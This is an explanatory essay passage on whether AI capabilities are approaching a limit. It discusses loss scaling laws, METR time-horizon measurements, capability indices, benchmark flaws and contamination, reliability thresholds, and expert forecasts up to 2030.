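Other causes can produce a similar curve. A pupil whose marks go from 90 to 97 to 99 out of 100 has almost no marks left to gain, and only a harder paper would show whether she is still improving. A faulty answer key is more misleading, because if it is wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, even pupils who know the subject perfectly will get about 80, whoever taught them and however long they study. Progress can also stop because a company runs out of money or electricity. In that case an extra pound would still buy some improvement, whereas close to a fundamental limit it would buy almost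 none.

### A curve that does level off

One well-known curve in AI does approach a fixed value. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text and measure its mistakes by a number called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. This is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and 4.6 when p is 1/100.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to their average loss:

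loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The first row of the table is roughly the largest model they trained on this plan, and the other rows multiply both its size and its text by ten.

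| Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computing as the one above it, but only halves the distance to 1.69. This resembles the pattern with the electrons, but E is there because nobody can fully predict what other people will write. If a document lists the results of coin tosses, even a genius can do no better than give each result a probability of one half, so the loss can't fall below 0.69 per toss. E therefore limits how well anyone can guess the next word, but it doesn't limit what a good guesser can do with its knowledge.

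A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability. Suppose a solution to a problem is 1,000 tokens long, and whether it is right depends on a single token. If the model's probability for the correct token rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss per token falls by only 0.0045, but the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

The 2022 figures are out of date. A 2024 reanalysis of the same experiments put E at about 1.82, so the floor itself was uncertain. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a stage developers add in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the advances in reasoning models during 2025 came largely without larger training runs.

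Just before those advances, making models larger seemed to be losing its effect. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test, and wondered whether ten times the money would now buy only a slightly better model. But reasoning models were already improving by a different method, so AI would still have been advancing even if GPT-4.5's method had reached a plateau.

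How well models predict text is still worth tracking. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. If perplexity stopped falling, that would suggest a model had learnt nearly all it could about predicting its text, and other tests would be needed to measure what it could do.

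### How long a task can a machine finish?

The best-known record of what models can do comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and plot the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

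| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year.

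Near a limit, each doubling should take longer than the last. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was one doubling about every seven months, and doublings have since become faster. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes her January 2026 forecast for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Her median was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

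The longest horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that it sometimes fails. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for the model.

The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. A slowdown would have been just as hard to detect, because a model that already solves nearly every task can't score much higher even if its abilities double. The November update added longer tasks, but according to its full title, these abilities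 are still getting harder to measure.

### Are the gains shrinking?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to get around the shortage of hard questions by putting many different tests on one scale. When models master the easier tests, their results on harder ones can still distinguish them. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two recent estimates of how fast the best models' scores are rising. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using its own version, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

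The underlying gains can grow even when the number of points gained each year is steady. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had tested, a rise of about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress has changed. The researchers fitted several curves to part of the record, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted results they had left out. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which they attribute to reasoning models. This method is better than choosing a curve by eye, but acceleration doesn't rule out a limit, since Stine's speeds also accelerated before they stopped rising.

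METR examined progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding, that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in the research, but called that figure very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

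METR saw no major obstacle in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learnt more, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

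Naam also points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of this time, and cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the acceleration could fade when spending slows. But more spending should not have sped up progress at a company close to a fundamental limit.

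Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in late November 2026 the leading models tied at 62 on another combined index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, when run at comparable settings. Models that improve at the same pace can tie without being near a limit, so the tie suggests a limit only if the score then stays at 62 while the effort keeps rising.

### What if the tests are bad?

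All of these trends depend on tests, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that the tests are too flawed to support claims of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which a program must fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

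That is 82 of the 500 problems in the whole set. If none of the 82 could be passed honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were scoring near 80%, so their scores could have levelled off there for the same reason the pupils' scores did with the faulty answer key.

The audit also found that some models could reproduce parts of the official solutions from memory, because both the problems and their solutions were on the internet. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes scores too high rather than too low. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test that used some unpublished software, leading models at first scored about 23%, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. As Landgrebe and Smith say, the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

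Researchers have found similar problems with other tests. When one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions was hidden, some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to do without having been trained on the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. That can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. If luck typically moves a rating by 10 points either way, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average.

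Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. But they admit that faulty tests don't show that the ability is missing, and shouldn't be treated as proof of their own claim that general machine intelligence is impossible. They also grant that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

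One such test is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the program has to work out a new rule each time from a few examples. Its organisers don't publish the questions they use for official scores. The leading models scored in the low single figures when it came out in March 2025, and the best passed 50% that December. Contamination also can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. In November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

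Landgrebe and Smith still expect continually renewed tests to show that machines do poorly on material absent from their training. Gains on such tests so far count against this prediction, but they don't show that machines can handle everything a person meets in a working life.

### Half the time is not reliable

METR's headline figure also sets a low standard, since it requires success only half the time. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this threshold doesn't measure reliability and that the chart covers only software. At the time, the chart put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Naam gives a figure of 4 hours at 80% success.

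Those two numbers fit a simple rule in which doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The odds are even at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours, and 4 to 1 (80%) at 4 hours. If the rule holds for shorter tasks, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% only at about 10 minutes. The 16-hour figure would be of little use to an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100.

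The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can mark every answer, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He adds that METR took its human times from a small and unrepresentative group of people.

Figures from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because they describe work that researchers wanted done, but they are much lower. Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

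OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more positive account of the same kind of work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

A rough calculation, treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours, shows how both accounts can be right. In March, doubling the length halved the odds of success, as in the rule above. Extrapolating back from three hours gives a 50% success rate on tasks of 54 minutes and an 80% rate on tasks of 13 minutes. In October, doubling the length cut the odds by only 37%, and the same method gives about 2 hours 20 minutes for 50% but only 17 minutes for 80%. So the agents got much better at long tasks, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely increased. Four success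 rates are too few to give exact values, but they do show that progress can look rapid when measured at 50% and nearly flat at 80%.

The nearly flat 80% horizon is the recent result that looks most like a limit, but it could have ordinary causes. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, and if more than one in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's adjustment allows for such tasks, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they delegated harder tasks, the success rate could stay the same even as the agents got better.

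If the gap between charts and real work stayed the same size, it would delay machines rather than stop them. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been growing.

### Work without an answer key

Progress is also slower where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

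The way developers train models helps explain this. Reinforcement learning needs quick scoring, which the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero, but nobody can score a new research direction that quickly. This may be a limit of the method, or a practical obstacle that better ways of judging answers would remove. Neither would show that machines are incapable of judgement, which people also learn from slow and unclear feedback.

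Today's systems also struggle with long office assignments. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. One task, set during a company takeover, gives the model about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some scores in other fields. These results are good evidence that today's systems fall well short of human-level intelligence. But a single low score on a new test doesn't show a trend, and models have improved quickly on other tests after starting near zero.

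### What experts expect

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Their opinion is only about current approaches. It will also be hard to tell whether they were right, because nobody has said how much a system can change and still count as a scaled-up version of a 2025 system.

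In an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI abilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. They noted that the best score on a set of difficult science questions had risen from about 75% to 85% in less than a year, and that the best score on a broader, harder exam had risen from 5% to 25%. The first test was already running short of questions that the best systems still got wrong, while the second had plenty left.

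The full report for 2026 considers three courses plausible up to 2030: progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. Its examples of possible causes of a plateau, shortages of data and energy, are practical obstacles.
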